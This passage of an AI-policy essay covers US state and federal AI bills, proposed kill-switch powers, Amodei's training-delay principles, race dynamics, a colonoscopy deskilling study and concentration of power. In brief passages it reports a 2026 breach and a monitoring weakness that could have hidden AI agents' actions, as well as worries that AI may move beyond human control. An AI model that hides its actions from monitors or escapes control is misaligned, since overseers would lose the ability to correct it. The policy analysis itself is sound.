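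### State law

States have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has SB 315. The California law is enforceable, but it gives no official the power to stop a training run, and companies have some room to treat it as paperwork. In thezvi's view, Anthropic keeps one safety framework "for real" and wrote another for SB 53.

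The technology industry would prefer one national set of AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposes even a three-year ban on state rules, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

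A president can't repeal a state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funds from states whose laws his administration considers onerous. Congress could override the states by statute, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill in 2026 even though CCIA had asked him to veto it. These are ordinary examples of democratic control, although none of them set the speed of frontier development.

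### Congress after the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Those measures can slow AI development without mentioning AI models. The votes are also stronger evidence of what voters want than the Future of Life Institute's poll, because the measures would take effect if passed.

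Several bills would let officials intervene. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Companies that did not comply could be fined up to $20 million a day.

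How such powers are drafted determines which incidents they cover. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Kill Switch Act covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, but the law might not have applied to that breach because it began in the company's own test, with an unreleased model.

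None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but Trump can veto what they pass. If every member votes, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. The FRONTIER Act could also lose the support of its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to changes that would preserve stricter state laws.

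On 30 November Amodei asked for legislation himself, proposing five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The most specific would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the others as risk assessments, independent testing with government authority to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing. Meanwhile, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days, with exemptions for safety and security research.

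Suppose a company produces a new frontier model every 120 days, or about three a year, and can't begin the next one without help from the last. A 14-day wait before using each new model would reduce that to 2.7 models a year, and a 90-day wait to 1.7. In practice the company could keep using its older models during the wait, so the effect would be smaller. The effect would grow as each model became more important to building its successor.

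Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote on the same day in favour of shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford but start-ups can't. Casar replied to Amodei that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

### Does competition drive both problems?

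The employees' letter blamed "intense competitive pressure" for the difficulty of slowing down alone, and Axios described the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 2 if both race, 4 if it races while the other slows, and 1 if it slows while the other races. Racing is worth one point more whatever the rival does, so both race and end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. A penalty of more than one point for racing would change each company's choice. A voluntary accord carries no such penalty unless breaking it would do enough damage to a company's reputation.

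The same logic appears in the argument that employers must replace workers or lose to rivals who do. It could explain both rushed safety work and harm to workers. But AI companies compete with one another, while employers compete with other firms in their own markets, often using models that already exist. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models in November. A law that slowed the development of new models would still let employers demand twice the output from workers using current ones.

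Money connects AI adoption more directly to the race between AI companies. Every firm that buys AI to keep up with its rivals adds to the revenue that AI companies can spend on their next model. Slower adoption would therefore weaken the race a little, though investors also fund it.

Competition doesn't fully determine what companies do, either. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of its lead. He also believes that companies can compete on safety, because rivals have to copy practices that draw job candidates to Anthropic. This probably works for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice, but it is less likely to work for a long delay that only a few insiders can confirm.

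### Can tired or deskilled people supervise AI?

The best-known evidence that people lose skill through AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study measured the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

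| Examinations | Patients | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by six percentage points, about a fifth of its earlier level. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

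Lost skill is only one possible explanation for the lower detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed at the centres could have lowered the rate. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Detection with AI in the second period was also lower than detection without it in the first. If the software helps, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well. The patients in the two periods were different people, and the comparison ends after three months.

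The study also measured how well doctors work without AI, but it didn't test whether they notice when AI is wrong. Doctors who have become worse at spotting problems themselves would probably miss more of the software's errors.

For software, the more likely problem is that reviewers who can't keep up may approve an agent's code without understanding it. At an AI company, that code could be part of the system that monitors the agents.

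The incidents of 2026 don't establish this link. Rested engineers make configuration errors too, and OpenAI hasn't said that its staff were overworked. The weakness that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring would have hidden them from an alert supervisor as easily as from a tired one. Still, researchers could confirm this link more easily than the other three, since companies could check whether their busiest reviewers miss more faults.

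### Obedient systems and the public

An AI system that obeys its operator perfectly can still take power away from the public. Under the accord, companies promise controls to ensure that their technology "behaves as intended", and an auditor can check this without asking whose intentions it serves. If a government agency used AI to track people who attend protests, the system would pass the audit as long as it identified them accurately and stopped when told to. An off-switch controlled by the agency would not restrain this kind of surveillance. Democrats in Congress plan to investigate federal agencies' AI surveillance tools.

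This shows that solving loss of control would leave other harms in place, but not that those harms make loss of control more likely. They might if the public could no longer make companies correct dangerous systems. For example, people too afraid of surveillance to protest would also be less able to demand safety tests.

Altman and Brockman suggest that the distinction could eventually stop holding. They warn that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". A system might do what its operators want by methods they can't understand. The operators would then be trusting it rather than controlling it, and would have no good way to tell the public what it was doing.

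### Control in few hands

Strict control can also concentrate power. Sacks argues that audits and risk assessments are fixed costs, which a company with one large family of models can absorb but a business with many small custom models can't. This is a fair objection to rules that apply to everyone, but the FRONTIER Act covers only developers who use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and the Kill Switch Act covers only systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. Those thresholds exempt most small firms, though safety advocates worry about small models too, especially ones that users can download and modify.

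In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives create a race to the bottom, but objects to the industry policing itself, especially under the leadership of the company that is winning. The leading firm gains if all the companies slow down and their ranking stays the same. Amodei partly answers this objection in his November essay, where he calls for the rules to be set in law, says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm. But his company would still have unusual influence over how those laws define a safe model.

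If the power moves to a government, an official who can suspend a dangerous model can also threaten to suspend a legal one whose maker has displeased the president. Trump has shown he is willing to intervene in a company's affairs. Lau and colleagues report that in November he directly lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive after signing the accord. Congress could reduce the danger by requiring published reasons, quick court review and an expiry date for each order.

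Concentration could raise or lower the risk of loss of control. Regulators can watch four companies more easily than four hundred. But when few people can see inside a system, fewer can notice its faults. METR and Redwood were able to review OpenAI's systems and find weaknesses only because the company gave them access.

### Distraction, scale and the cost of delay

Critics of extinction warnings say that they distract from current harms and make AI companies' products sound more powerful. Their suspicion about motives is reasonable. Amodei published his second essay eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% on the morning that the training delay made headlines. Tech Trenches concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little effect on the price. Anthropic's prospectus also warned investors that safety measures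 could reduce its revenue, which is evidence against the view that the warnings are only marketing, and the warnings could be true even if the company profits from them.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants, on whether such warnings distract people. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. However, a headline in a survey is a weak test of what years of coverage do, and a legislature has limited time, so one issue can displace another there even if it doesn't in public opinion. The bills before the new Congress nevertheless deal with data centres, retraining and civil rights as well as frontier models. Distraction is a more serious danger when lawmakers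 write the rules. The first of the accord's four layers contains controls on hacking, weapons and misaligned models, but none on jobs or dependence on chatbots. The other three layers check whether those controls work.

People who fear extinction reply that an error on that scale would be final, so even a small chance that AI kills everyone matters far more than loneliness and longer hours. This is a good reason to spend more effort on loss of control than its probability alone would suggest, but not to neglect everything else, because the measures often don't compete. A limit on working hours, for example, takes no resources from a safety team. A public that can still organise, understand the issue and change the law is also one of the few things that could make a company stop.

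Slowing AI development could also delay medical cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a slowdown delays an AI-developed cure by six months. The delay would lead to 50,000 deaths. With a world population of eight billion, the slowdown would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about six in a million.

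Almost any delay looks justified by that standard, which is a reason to distrust the calculation. Nobody can measure a change in risk of six in a million, and a slowdown might increase the risk. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI first. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to make this objection weaker than Amodei believes. They disagree more about how quickly China could catch up, and whether it would also slow down if asked, than about the value of the lives at stake.
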